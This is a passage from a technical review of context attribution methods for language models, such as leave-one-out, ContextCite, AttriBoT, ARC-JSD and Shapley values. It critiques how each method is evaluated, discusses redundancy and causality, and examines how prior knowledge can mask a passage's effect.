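| A and B | 3.2 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 4.0 | 0.85 |
| B and C | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The sums put the first two rows in the wrong order and the others in the right one, which gives an LDS of 0.8.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, with up to 1,000 examples from each. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both measures, and more ablations could improve its results. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

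The LDS somewhat favours ContextCite, because it tests predictions of random ablations and ContextCite fits its weights to random ablations. Both measures are also partly circular, because they evaluate removal scores by removing more text. Prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the context to take over the model's response, provides more independent evidence. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases. But an injected command replaces the whole response, which is about as large an effect as a source can have, so the figure is weaker evidence about sources that contribute one fact among many.

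ContextCite also assumes that the effects of different sources roughly add up. It suggests holding out a few ablations and calculating the LDS on them to check whether the linear model fits a particular answer. Few other methods include such a check.

### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

Exact leave-one-out requires one pass for the full prompt and another for each source. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a long document split into sentences, that can cost far more than writing the answer did. AttriBoT combines several shortcuts:

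- The model stores its intermediate results for the text before the deleted source and reuses them. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times faster.
- The method scores whole paragraphs first, then scores sentences only in the best ones. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
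- A smaller model from the same family scores the large model's answer. On the same dataset, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter one, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.
- The small model can also make a shortlist for the large model to score. The ten sources that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with exceptionally high scores from the large model.

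Liu and colleagues tested these shortcuts on about 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering datasets. They calculated exact leave-one-out scores for the large model and used a statistical test for outliers to identify the most important sources. They measured how near the top each shortcut ranked those sources. Together, the shortcuts could make scoring more than 300 times faster, which is about 30 times faster than generating the answer. On HotpotQA, where people had labelled the important sentences, the shortcuts' mean average precision (a measure of how near the top the labelled sentences rank) was only about 10% lower than that of exact leave-one-out.

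Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. But they measured accuracy as agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, which AttriBoT is designed to approximate and ContextCite isn't. They also use "faithful" to mean close to those scores. If leave-one-out misjudges a passage, a good approximation will misjudge it in the same way.

The results for small models also leave it unclear whether the scores measure a passage's influence on the model or its support for the answer. Influence should depend on the model, unlike support. Yet the 1-billion-parameter model gives scores similar to the large model's, even though it didn't write the answers and has presumably learned fewer facts. The high correlation alone can't show whether models from one family use passages in much the same way or the scores mostly reflect which sentence contains the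 answer.

In a later paper, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm whose number of model calls does not depend on prompt length. It estimates the leave-one-out scores of all tokens to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. They also prove that no algorithm in their setting can do fundamentally better. The result relies on an assumption about how stable the model's output is when parts of the prompt are removed. They found behaviour consistent with that assumption, but tested the algorithm only on a small retrieval task.

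None of this helps if the provider hides the probabilities. A provider may also return probabilities for newly generated text but not for an answer the user supplies. An operator could instead score a closed model's answer with an open model. Liu and colleagues got somewhat worse but still useful results when they used a small model from a different family. They didn't test this on a closed model, and nobody could check the approximation without that model's true scores.

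### Comparing every possible next word

The likelihood-drop score considers only the words in the original answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, present ARC-JSD, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token. It removes one sentence at a time, keeps the original answer fixed, and adds up the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two distributions at each position:

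$$\text{score}_i = \sum_t \operatorname{JSD}\left(P_t,\, P_t^{-i}\right)$$

$P_t$ is the distribution for the $t$-th token with the full context, and $P_t^{-i}$ is the distribution without sentence $i$. To compute the divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the method first averages them to get $M$:

$$\operatorname{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

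Identical distributions give zero, and distributions with no token in common give $\log 2$, or about 0.69. This limits how much a single token can add to the total, whereas the likelihood-drop score can grow without limit as one token's probability approaches zero.

The divergence also gives less weight to small changes, but this doesn't always fix the problem with passage B. The table shows both scores for the thirteen-token answer, assuming that one alternative token has all the remaining probability at each position.

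| Score | Passage A (the year falls from 0.9 to 0.3) | Passage B (twelve other tokens fall slightly) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood drop | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| JSD, if the twelve fall from 0.88 to 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| JSD, if the twelve fall from 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

In the second row, A is well ahead. In the third row, the probabilities of the twelve tokens change by the same ratio as before, but they start close to 1, and B is ahead again. JSD is also never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence made the answer more or less likely.

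Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD with four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets. They counted a result as correct if the dataset marks the highest-scoring sentence as containing the evidence. ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the earlier methods, which included ContextCite, and up to three times faster. Its speed advantage depends on the length of the context. On a dataset whose contexts average 94 sentences, ContextCite with 32 ablations took less computation than ARC-JSD but was less accurate.

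Unlike the top-$k$ drop and the LDS, this test compares a method's output with the sentences that people marked as supporting the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out such human labels as evidence of faithfulness. A model may answer from memory or from another sentence, and a method that correctly reported this would score lower. The accuracy figure therefore shows that ARC-JSD is good at finding the evidence, which helps readers verify an answer, but it does not show whether the model relied on that evidence.

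Scoring each token separately is more informative. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", the word "two" had the highest divergence. In an answer about who founded a shipbuilding company, pieces of the founders' names, such as "Am" and "Wil", had higher divergence than the rest of the sentence. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the removed sentence affected the facts more than the phrasing.

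If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues recommend telling the user that the model used no evidence from the passages. They consider this more faithful than naming the highest-scoring sentence. But if two sentences state the same fact, both could score near zero even though the model used that fact, and the message would be wrong.

MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues published in 2024, uses the model's internals as well as its output. It first finds the answer tokens whose predicted probabilities shift when the context is missing. It then traces each of those predictions back to particular context tokens using gradients, which measure how much a prediction would respond to a tiny change in a token's vector. Qi and colleagues present MIRAGE as a more faithful alternative to citations that the model writes itself, since it draws on the computation behind the answer.

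That is a reasonable argument against relying on written citations, but a gradient is only an approximation. When a model is already certain of a word, tiny changes to the input barely affect the word's probability, even if removing the whole passage would. In the test by Li and colleagues, MIRAGE was less accurate than ARC-JSD and, by their estimate, needed about four times as much computation. But they had to add up MIRAGE's token scores to rank sentences, which it wasn't designed for.

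### Measuring at the disputed word

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested several of these approaches on the harder question of whether a value in the answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. They replaced the value with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They labelled the original claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original value. They checked how well each score separated the two groups of claims in six open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

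| What the method compares | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The full distribution at the value's token (JSD), with and without all passages | 0.789 |
| The model's uncertainty at the value's token, with and without all passages | 0.788 |
| The likelihood of the whole sentence, with and without all passages | 0.669 |
| The likelihood of the whole sentence, with and without one passage (largest drop) | 0.613 |

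Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across the models. ContextCite, run on one model with 64 ablations, scored 0.507, no better than guessing. These methods were not designed to identify memory and may still rank passages well, but a low likelihood-drop score is weak evidence that a claim came from memory.

The table also suggests how much small changes in other words matter. Measuring at the value's token instead of over the whole sentence raised the average by about 0.12, while removing all the passages instead of one raised it by about 0.06. Abbas and colleagues explain that a typical sentence has about a dozen tokens, only one of which carries the disputed value, much as in the bridge example. The gain from measuring at the token was statistically significant in three of the six models. Some groups were small; for example, only 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's 426 claims came from memory.

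The researchers knew which value to examine because they had replaced it themselves. When they scored every number in the answer instead, the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. An operator who doesn't know which value to examine would therefore lose much of the advantage.

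## Passages that repeat or depend on one another

Suppose the operator has solved every measurement problem described so far. An answer scores 1 if it gives 1931 as the year the Ostrey Bridge opened, and 0 otherwise. The model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and it learned nothing about the bridge in training. Leave-one-out can still mislead, because the effect of deleting a passage depends on what the other passages contain.

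If we add a passage C that also gives the year, either A or C is enough, so deleting just one of them doesn't change the answer. Both therefore score 0, even though deleting them together would remove the year from the answer. A user who skips the lowest-ranked passages would miss the only ones that contain the year.

In the version without C, only B connects "the estuary crossing" in A with the Ostrey Bridge. Deleting either A or B lowers the value from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although all the passages together raised the value by only 1.

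Repetition and dependence can also combine. Suppose A and C both date "the estuary crossing" and only B names the bridge. A and C each score 0 because the other still supplies the date, while B scores 1. Leave-one-out therefore ranks B highest, even though it is the only passage without a date.

### Shapley values

Game theory has a standard way to divide a result among contributors who overlap, and Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to retrieved documents. Imagine starting with no passages and adding them one at a time, in every possible order. A passage's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the value of the answer when its turn comes. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ passages and $v(S)$ is the value of the answer that the model gives with only the passages in $S$, then

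$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The redundant passages A and C can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first supplies the year and gets 1, and the other gets 0, so each averages 1/2. When the model needs both A and B, whichever comes last completes the answer and gets 1, so each again averages 1/2. In the combined example, B completes the answer in four of the six orders, and A and C in one each, so B's value is 2/3 and A and C each have a value of 1/6.

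Shapley values always add up to the difference between answering with all the passages and answering with none, so two redundant passages can't both score zero if the answer needed one of them. Redundancy also causes problems for leave-one-out outside retrieval. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave every agent in a team of language models an identical clone, and leave-one-out failed because the clone could take over the missing agent's work.

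Calculating exact Shapley values requires a value for every subset of the passages. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets, compared with the 11 prompts that leave-one-out requires, and twenty passages have more than a million. With ten passages, an operator who generated 25 answers per prompt to reduce noise would need 25,600 answers to explain one answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* therefore treats exact Shapley values as feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also calls the assumption that documents are independent unrealistic, because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

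*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by having a language model break the answer into key points and judge how well each source supports each point. It then calculates Shapley values from those judgments instead of generating a new answer for every subset of sources. On all its datasets, it beat leave-one-out both at matching labelled sources and at approximating full Shapley values. But a source can support a key point without having influenced the model, so these scores measure support more than dependence.

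Even exact Shapley values don't measure the effect of removing a passage from the full prompt. That effect is the difference between the results with the full prompt and with the prompt without passage $i$, and it has a weight of only $1/n$ in the formula. With ten passages, it gets a tenth of the weight, and the rest goes to comparisons between smaller sets of passages, which the model never received for the original answer.

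If a publisher withdraws passage A while C remains, the answer still gives the same year, so A's leave-one-out score of 0 is correct. If the model needs both A and B, it can't answer once A is withdrawn. A's Shapley value is one half in both cases. Nematov and colleagues likewise found that their scores alone couldn't distinguish duplicate documents from complementary ones.

### Two matches and one forest

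Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the idea behind leave-one-out to Hume, who defined a cause by the condition that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". They test the idea on two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. If the forest needs both matches to burn down, each match is a cause under Hume's condition. If either match is enough, which philosophers call overdetermination, removing just one match would not have prevented the fire, so neither meets the condition.

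Halpern and Pearl still test for dependence, but under a contingency, which is a change to some of the other facts. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match counts as a cause of the actual fire. The second match counts as a cause for the same reason. To apply this test to passages, the operator would delete C and then check whether also deleting A changes the year.

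Without a restriction, this test would count too many events as causes. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires approaching a house, one of which burns it down before the other arrives. If someone had prevented the earlier fire, whether the house burned would have depended on the later one, so the test would count the later fire as a cause even though it didn't burn the house. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow only contingencies that don't interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome.

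When passages A and C both give the year, the model may combine them, or it may copy the year from A and ignore C. Either way, the year survives if the operator deletes one passage and disappears if the operator deletes both, so the operator can't determine from deletions which happened. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem in *Responsibility and Blame*, where Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Both throws count as causes if the description records only who threw, but only Suzy's does if it also records which rock hit the bottle. For a language model, the equivalent fact would have to come from its internal computation.

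Chockler and Halpern also replace the yes-or-no notion of a cause with a number. An event's degree of responsibility is $1/(c+1)$, where $c$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporting vote has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before the outcome depended on any one remaining vote, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. An event that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0.

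The table applies this measure to the bridge examples, with a passage's absence as the only possible change.

| What the model needs | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | A: 0, C: 0 | A: 1/2, C: 1/2 | A: 1/2, C: 1/2 |
| A and B | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 1/2, B: 1/2 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| B, and either A or C | B: 1, A: 0, C: 0 | B: 2/3, A: 1/6, C: 1/6 | B: 1, A: 1/2, C: 1/2 |

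Unlike Shapley values, responsibility separates the first two rows. A responsibility of 1/3 also means that two other passages would have to be removed before removing this one changed the answer. However, the scores don't add up to a fixed total, and the operator has to decide what counts as a changed answer. Chockler and Halpern show that calculating responsibility is computationally hard in general, but with ten passages, removing each passage and each pair of passages takes only 55 altered prompts.

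These definitions remain open to dispute. Halpern later proposed a stricter one in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), under which the contingency can only hold other facts as they actually were. The second match must then stay lit, so the two matches together are the cause of the overdetermined fire, and each is part of that cause. This definition would favour deleting redundant passages as a group. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove a definition of causation right and aims to show that his is useful.

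Lawyers face the same problem. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the structural definition with Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Passage A meets this test even when C repeats it, because A and the question together are enough to produce the year and the question alone is not.

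### Copying a passage, and removing two

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) looked for these effects in real questions. They gave the model five retrieved passages, then removed one, replaced it with a passage on a related topic that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it. Where possible, they chose a passage that the model reported using and that the dataset lists as evidence, so their results describe important passages rather than typical ones.

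Qwen-3 8B answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar dataset. GPT-5.2 answered 100 from HotpotQA. Both models ran at temperature zero.

Jain and Vedam mainly measured whether the answer was correct and what share of the passages the model reported using were listed as evidence, which they call grounding. They didn't measure text similarity. The table gives the average fall in correctness and grounding on HotpotQA, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means a rise.

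| Model and change | Fall in correctness | Fall in grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, remove | 0.300 (0.225 to 0.375) | 0.430 (0.350 to 0.506) |
| Qwen-3 8B, replace | 0.315 (0.240 to 0.390) | 0.470 (0.392 to 0.543) |
| Qwen-3 8B, duplicate | 0.000 (−0.025 to 0.025) | −0.023 (−0.045 to −0.001) |
| GPT-5.2, remove | 0.210 (0.120 to 0.310) | 0.303 (0.227 to 0.382) |
| GPT-5.2, replace | 0.200 (0.100 to 0.300) | 0.345 (0.267 to 0.427) |
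| GPT-5.2, duplicate | 0.020 (−0.030 to 0.070) | −0.002 (−0.032 to 0.030) |

Removing one passage cut Qwen's share of correct answers from 58.5% to 28.5%. In a separate run with no passages, it answered 22% correctly. On 2WikiMultihopQA, correctness fell by 0.150 when a passage was removed, 0.170 when it was replaced and 0.030 when it was duplicated.

The duplication results also show what leave-one-out would find for a redundant passage. Deleting the added copy would restore the original prompt, so it would change correctness by the same amount as adding the copy did, in the opposite direction. For Qwen, deleting one copy of the passage lowers correctness by 0.300 when it is the only copy in the prompt but doesn't change correctness on average when there are two, even though the passage contains the same information in both prompts.

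Duplication still changed which passages the models reported using. Jain and Vedam combine changes in those reports, in the answer and in the model's stated confidence into a "trace divergence" score between 0 and 1. For Qwen, the score was 0.074 after duplication and 0.632 after removal. The removal score is high partly because the model can't report using a passage that is gone. If a copy has its own label, a model that lists both copies changes its report without using any new information.

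An answer can depend on a passage even if replacing the passage doesn't change whether the answer is correct. Asked for the birth year of a manga illustrator, the model answered 1970 with the original passages and 1968 after a replacement. The correct year was 1962, so both answers were wrong. A text-change score might detect this difference, which a correctness score would miss.

To test for interactions, Jain and Vedam took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found two supporting passages. They removed each passage separately and then both together, and measured F1, the word overlap with the correct answer. F1 fell by 0.205 and 0.186 when they removed one passage at a time, and by 0.493 when they removed both. They give no confidence intervals for these figures.

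They conclude that removing both passages is far more harmful than removing either one, but on average, removing both lowered F1 by only 0.046 more than removing the more damaging passage for the same question. The gap between the averages looks larger because the more damaging passage is the first in some questions and the second in others. If removing the first ruins half the answers and removing the second ruins the other half, each has an average effect of 0.5 and removing both has an effect of 1, even though for every question, removing one of the passages does as much harm as removing both.

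The clearest evidence that passages interact comes from 7 of the 51 questions (13.7%), where removing either passage alone did not harm the answer but removing both did. In one, the model had to identify a book series using articles on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. It still answered correctly when only one article was removed, whichever it was, but named the wrong series when both were.

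Jain and Vedam call this pattern "strong complementary" and say the model needs both passages. Their results suggest the opposite, because the model could answer with either one, possibly helped by what it already knew. Leave-one-out would have scored both passages at zero. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. It may also be higher in ordinary document collections, because HotpotQA's questions are meant to require separate facts from separate documents.

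### How well leave-one-out approximates the full calculation

Nematov and colleagues compared leave-one-out with exact Shapley values on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. Each question came with ten documents: five relevant, four on topic but unhelpful, and one irrelevant. They valued a set of documents by the log-probability of the original answer given that set, so leave-one-out was the likelihood-drop score. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

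Most methods agreed with the Shapley values about the top document in roughly 80% of cases. Leave-one-out did worse further down the ranking and was one of the two worst methods at approximating the full calculation. ContextCite and Kernel SHAP, a similar method, had correlations above 0.95 with the exact values after testing 100 of the 1,024 subsets.

The researchers also tried every set of $k$ documents to find the one whose joint removal made the original answer least likely. They then measured what share of that set appeared in each method's top $k$. The table gives the average share for the three models on Natural Questions, along with the share expected from random choice.

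| Documents removed together | Leave-one-out | ContextCite (32 subsets) | Exact Shapley values | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

For five documents, leave-one-out was only 0.10 better than a random choice. On BioASQ, it scored between 0.65 and 0.76 across models and set sizes, compared with 0.78 to 0.82 for Shapley values. A low figure means that the five top-ranked documents are often not the five whose removal together would affect the answer most. The individual leave-one-out scores can still be correct, because each one measures the effect of a single deletion.

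Shapley values missed about a quarter of the documents on Natural Questions, which Nematov and colleagues attribute to relationships between documents. They examined these relationships with invented facts, so that the model couldn't answer from memory. For one question, two documents described the traditional greeting in a place called Blimpton. Whichever document came first scored higher, even after the researchers swapped their order.

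They call this position bias, but the answers suggest it arose because the model took its wording from whichever document came first. With one document first, the model wrote that people greet each other by "touching elbows", and with the other first, it wrote "elbow-touch greeting". Each phrase came from the document placed first. The score measures the probability of the exact original wording, so it would favour the document that supplied that wording, even though both contained the fact.

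In another test, the model had to combine two documents, one naming the most popular actor on a fictional planet and the other giving her salary. Every method scored the salary document higher, and the same imbalance appeared on average across the 20 questions of this kind. Nematov and colleagues consider this unfair to the document that names the actor. But a model that sees only one actor's salary might well guess that she is the most popular one. If so, the answer depended less on the document naming her, and that document's lower score is correct.

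### Deleting near-identical passages together

RAGONITE partly fixes redundancy by grouping near-identical passages. If A and C form a group, deleting the group removes the year, and the group scores 1.

The grouping algorithm, DBSCAN, links passages whose embeddings are within a set distance of each other and groups all passages connected by these links. RAGONITE uses a distance of 0.005, which typically produced groups of no more than two or three among ten pieces of evidence. Saha Roy and colleagues wanted small groups because large ones would make the explanations less specific. Small groups are a reasonable goal for an interface, but passages in different groups can still contain the same facts.

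If the distance is one minus the cosine similarity, two passages need a similarity of at least 0.995 to be linked directly. Paraphrases can fall well below this. Cao's paraphrase about polar bears had a similarity of only 0.82 to the original, although that was a single sentence and a different embedding model. If C reads "Traffic first crossed the Ostrey Bridge in the spring of 1931", it may not join A's group, in which case both passages will score 0 again.

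The opposite mistake is also possible. A passage that misprints the year as 1913 may otherwise be almost identical to A, so the two could be grouped together. Deleting the group removes both the fact and its contradiction, and the single score can't show in which direction each passage influenced the answer. RAGONITE's test collection contains many pages that could be wrongly grouped this way, such as test reports for successive software versions, which closely resemble one another but each contain some unique information.

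Partial overlap is harder still, and RAGONITE's design creates it. Because each piece of evidence includes its neighbouring text, a fact in one paragraph can also appear in the evidence for the paragraphs on either side. If the retriever returns a large table and one of its rows as separate evidence, their embeddings may be too far apart for the two to be grouped. Deleting the row then leaves a copy in the table, where the model can still read the answer.

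Grouping also can't correct the double counting that occurs when the model needs several passages. In the combined bridge example, the group of A and C scores 1 and B scores 1, for a total of 2. These scores are still more useful than giving A and C zero, and clustering slightly improved RAGONITE's results in its developers' own test.

An operator who cares about one fact could instead delete every passage that states it, in any wording. Comparing neighbouring text is not enough to find them all. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 157 facts in long visual documents, chosen partly to include repeated ones. Of these, 59 had a copy elsewhere in the input, and 56 of those had a copy on another page.

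Tests of removal methods may also contain too few repeated facts. *One Fact, Many Places* describes a procedure that hides each part of a page in turn, selects the part whose removal makes the answer least predictable, and discards ambiguous cases. Among 145 questions about single pages, the procedure kept 78 of the 115 whose fact appeared once, but only 11 of the 30 whose fact appeared more than once. A test set built this way would underrepresent repeated facts, which leave-one-out handles worst. Even if an operator deletes every passage giving 1931, the model may still have the fact in its memory.

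## When the model already knows the answer

Suppose the model learned in training that the Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931. It gives "1931" a probability of 0.97 with passage A in the prompt and 0.90 without it (invented figures), so A's likelihood-drop score is $\log(0.97/0.90) = 0.07$. Given the same question and passage, a model whose training data never mentioned the bridge might give "1931" a probability of 0.95 with the passage and 0.01 without it, for a score of 4.55.

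Deleting a passage from the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so what the model learned in training can hide the passage's effect on the answer, much as a second passage can. A user who sees a score of 0.07 can't tell whether A is irrelevant, like a passage about herons, or states a fact the model had already learned.

The remedies for redundant passages don't work here. The operator can't delete the model's memory along with a passage. Shapley values don't help either, because if the model gives 1931 even with an empty prompt, the passages add no value to divide, and A's share is zero. To give A any credit, the operator would have to count the memory as another contributor. If either A or the memory is enough to produce the year, each would then get 1/2, but calculating this requires a copy of the model that hasn't memorized the year.

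Masking is probably common. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, reports that retrieved passages rarely conflict with what models already know. It also reports that models rely on memory more often in common-sense question answering, where conflicts are fewer. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) warns that large models may owe some of their high scores on RAG benchmarks to prior knowledge, because metrics that match answer strings don't show whether a model remembered the answer or read it in the passage.

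Even so, passages can influence an answer that the model already knows. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with passages on questions they had answered correctly without any. With clean passages, GPT-4o deviated from the correct answer in 37.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 41.7%. With false passages, the rates were 56.8% and 56.3%. The rates for clean passages seem high, and some of those deviations may be differences in wording.

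### Training a model on half of the evidence

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller created masking on purpose. They scored the parts of a prompt, trained the model on some of the same material, and then scored the parts again.

In their motivating example, a documentation passage correctly states that a command works in version 1.x of pandas, a software library. The model may already know this, so the passage may get a low score. A system that discards low-scoring text would then throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

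They distinguish two kinds of contribution. A passage contributes at the text level if the response depends on having its text in the prompt, and at the knowledge level if the knowledge it carries contributes to the response. The two coincide when the model lacks the fact but differ when the model already has it.

The experiment used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six segments of text, three from the training corpus and three from a corpus that the researchers held back. GPT-4o picked the most relevant segments for each question and edited the shuffled segments into one smooth document. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

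The four scoring methods tested were ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring pieces. A piece's score is either twice the drop in the answer's likelihood when the piece is removed or the gain in likelihood when the piece is the only text in the prompt, whichever is larger. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with those for the context.

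### Measures based on correct answers

Trinh and colleagues judge a method by whether its top $k$ segments help the model answer correctly. They measure the original model's accuracy with no context, with all six segments, with only the top $k$, and with everything except the top $k$ ("rest"):

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

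Suppose accuracy is 50% with no context and 90% with the full context, a gain of 40 points. If the top segment alone gives 70%, its sufficiency is 20/40, or 0.50. If removing only that segment lowers accuracy to 80%, its necessity is 10/40, or 0.25. The task score is the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.25} = 0.35$.

Ranking consistency compares a method's order of segments before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap, where $A_d$ is the share of segments that the two top-$d$ lists have in common:

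$$\text{consistency} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d}\rho^{\,d-1}A_d$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, half the weight goes to agreement on the top segment, a quarter to agreement on the top two, and so on. Because a method could be consistently wrong, the researchers also take the harmonic mean of the task score $T$ and the consistency $C$, $2TC/(T+C)$.

Source separation tests whether the scores reveal where knowledge came from. A rule turns each score into a label, either "in the weights" or "in the context only", and the result is the share of correct labels:

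$$\text{source separation} = \frac{\text{segments with the correct label}}{\text{all segments}}$$

This test uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context but the original model doesn't. Since each question has three segments of each kind, guessing gives 0.5.

### What changed after training

The table gives the consistency of each method and its task score for the single top segment.

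| Method | Consistency, Llama 3 8B | Consistency, Qwen3 8B | Consistency, Qwen3 32B | Task score, Llama 3 8B | Task score, Qwen3 8B | Task score, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

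Consistency ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six segments score about 0.31 on average, because $A_d$ averages $d/6$. On the two smaller models, AttriBoT's and TracLLM's rankings after fine-tuning therefore had little in common with their rankings before it.

The scores from the three likelihood-based methods also shifted lower after fine-tuning, as expected from masking. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, but its low task scores show that a stable method can still pick unhelpful segments.

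TracLLM had the best task score in seven of the nine combinations of model and $k$ (from one to three segments), perhaps because it also tests each piece alone, which is close to how sufficiency is measured. On Qwen3 32B, its top segment alone recovered 86% of the gain from the full context, but removing that segment lost only 25% of the gain. For the other three methods, removing the top segment lost 5% to 7% of the gain. The remaining segments could evidently supply much of the same information.

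These ratios may be based on only a few questions. For Llama, all 18 sufficiency and necessity values for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, after rounding. That would happen if the full context had helped with a net total of eight questions, in which case a single question would change a ratio by 0.125. Trinh and colleagues don't report this net total.

Likelihood-based tests ranked the methods differently. TracLLM had the best combined score on average, but it came third of four on the linear datamodeling score for every model and dataset in the main comparison. ContextCite came first each time. On Qwen3 8B, AttriBoT had the largest drop from removing one source on all three datasets. Trinh and colleagues argue, plausibly, that these tests favour methods that share the tests' assumptions. But they ran the likelihood-based tests on general question answering and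 news summaries, and the task-based ones on the cybersecurity questions, so some of the disagreement may come from the data.

On source separation, every method stayed close to 0.5. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama.

A method that measured dependence perfectly would probably have scored 0.5 too. The test keeps only questions that the fine-tuned model can answer with no context, so the correct choice depends on none of the six segments, including the three from the held-back corpus. A perfect method would give all six a dependence score of zero, and the labelling rule would mark them all "in the weights". Only half of those labels would be correct, because the reference labels record which corpus a segment came from, which may not be where the answer came from.

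The rule also creates false contrasts. For AttriBoT, a segment gets the label "in the context only" if it has at least a sixth of the total positive score. A segment with a negligible score of 0.01 meets that threshold if the other five score zero. As with RAGONITE's percentages, the rescaling discards the size of the scores. The experiment still shows that an operator can't determine an answer's source from these scores.

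### Fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining

Trinh and colleagues report no control in which they fine-tuned a model on unrelated text. Any training changes the weights and can reorder segments with similar scores. If training on gardening articles had lowered ContextCite's consistency on Qwen3 8B to 0.45, the 0.39 after training on relevant text would be little evidence of an effect from prior knowledge. If consistency had been 0.90 after training on the gardening articles, the case for masking would be much stronger.

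It is also unclear what the models learned. When the researchers define source separation, they say the questions and correct answers come from the training set, but elsewhere they describe that set as a corpus of documents. If training included the questions, the models could have memorised the answers without learning the facts in the segments. The jump to 96.8% would fit that explanation but doesn't prove it.

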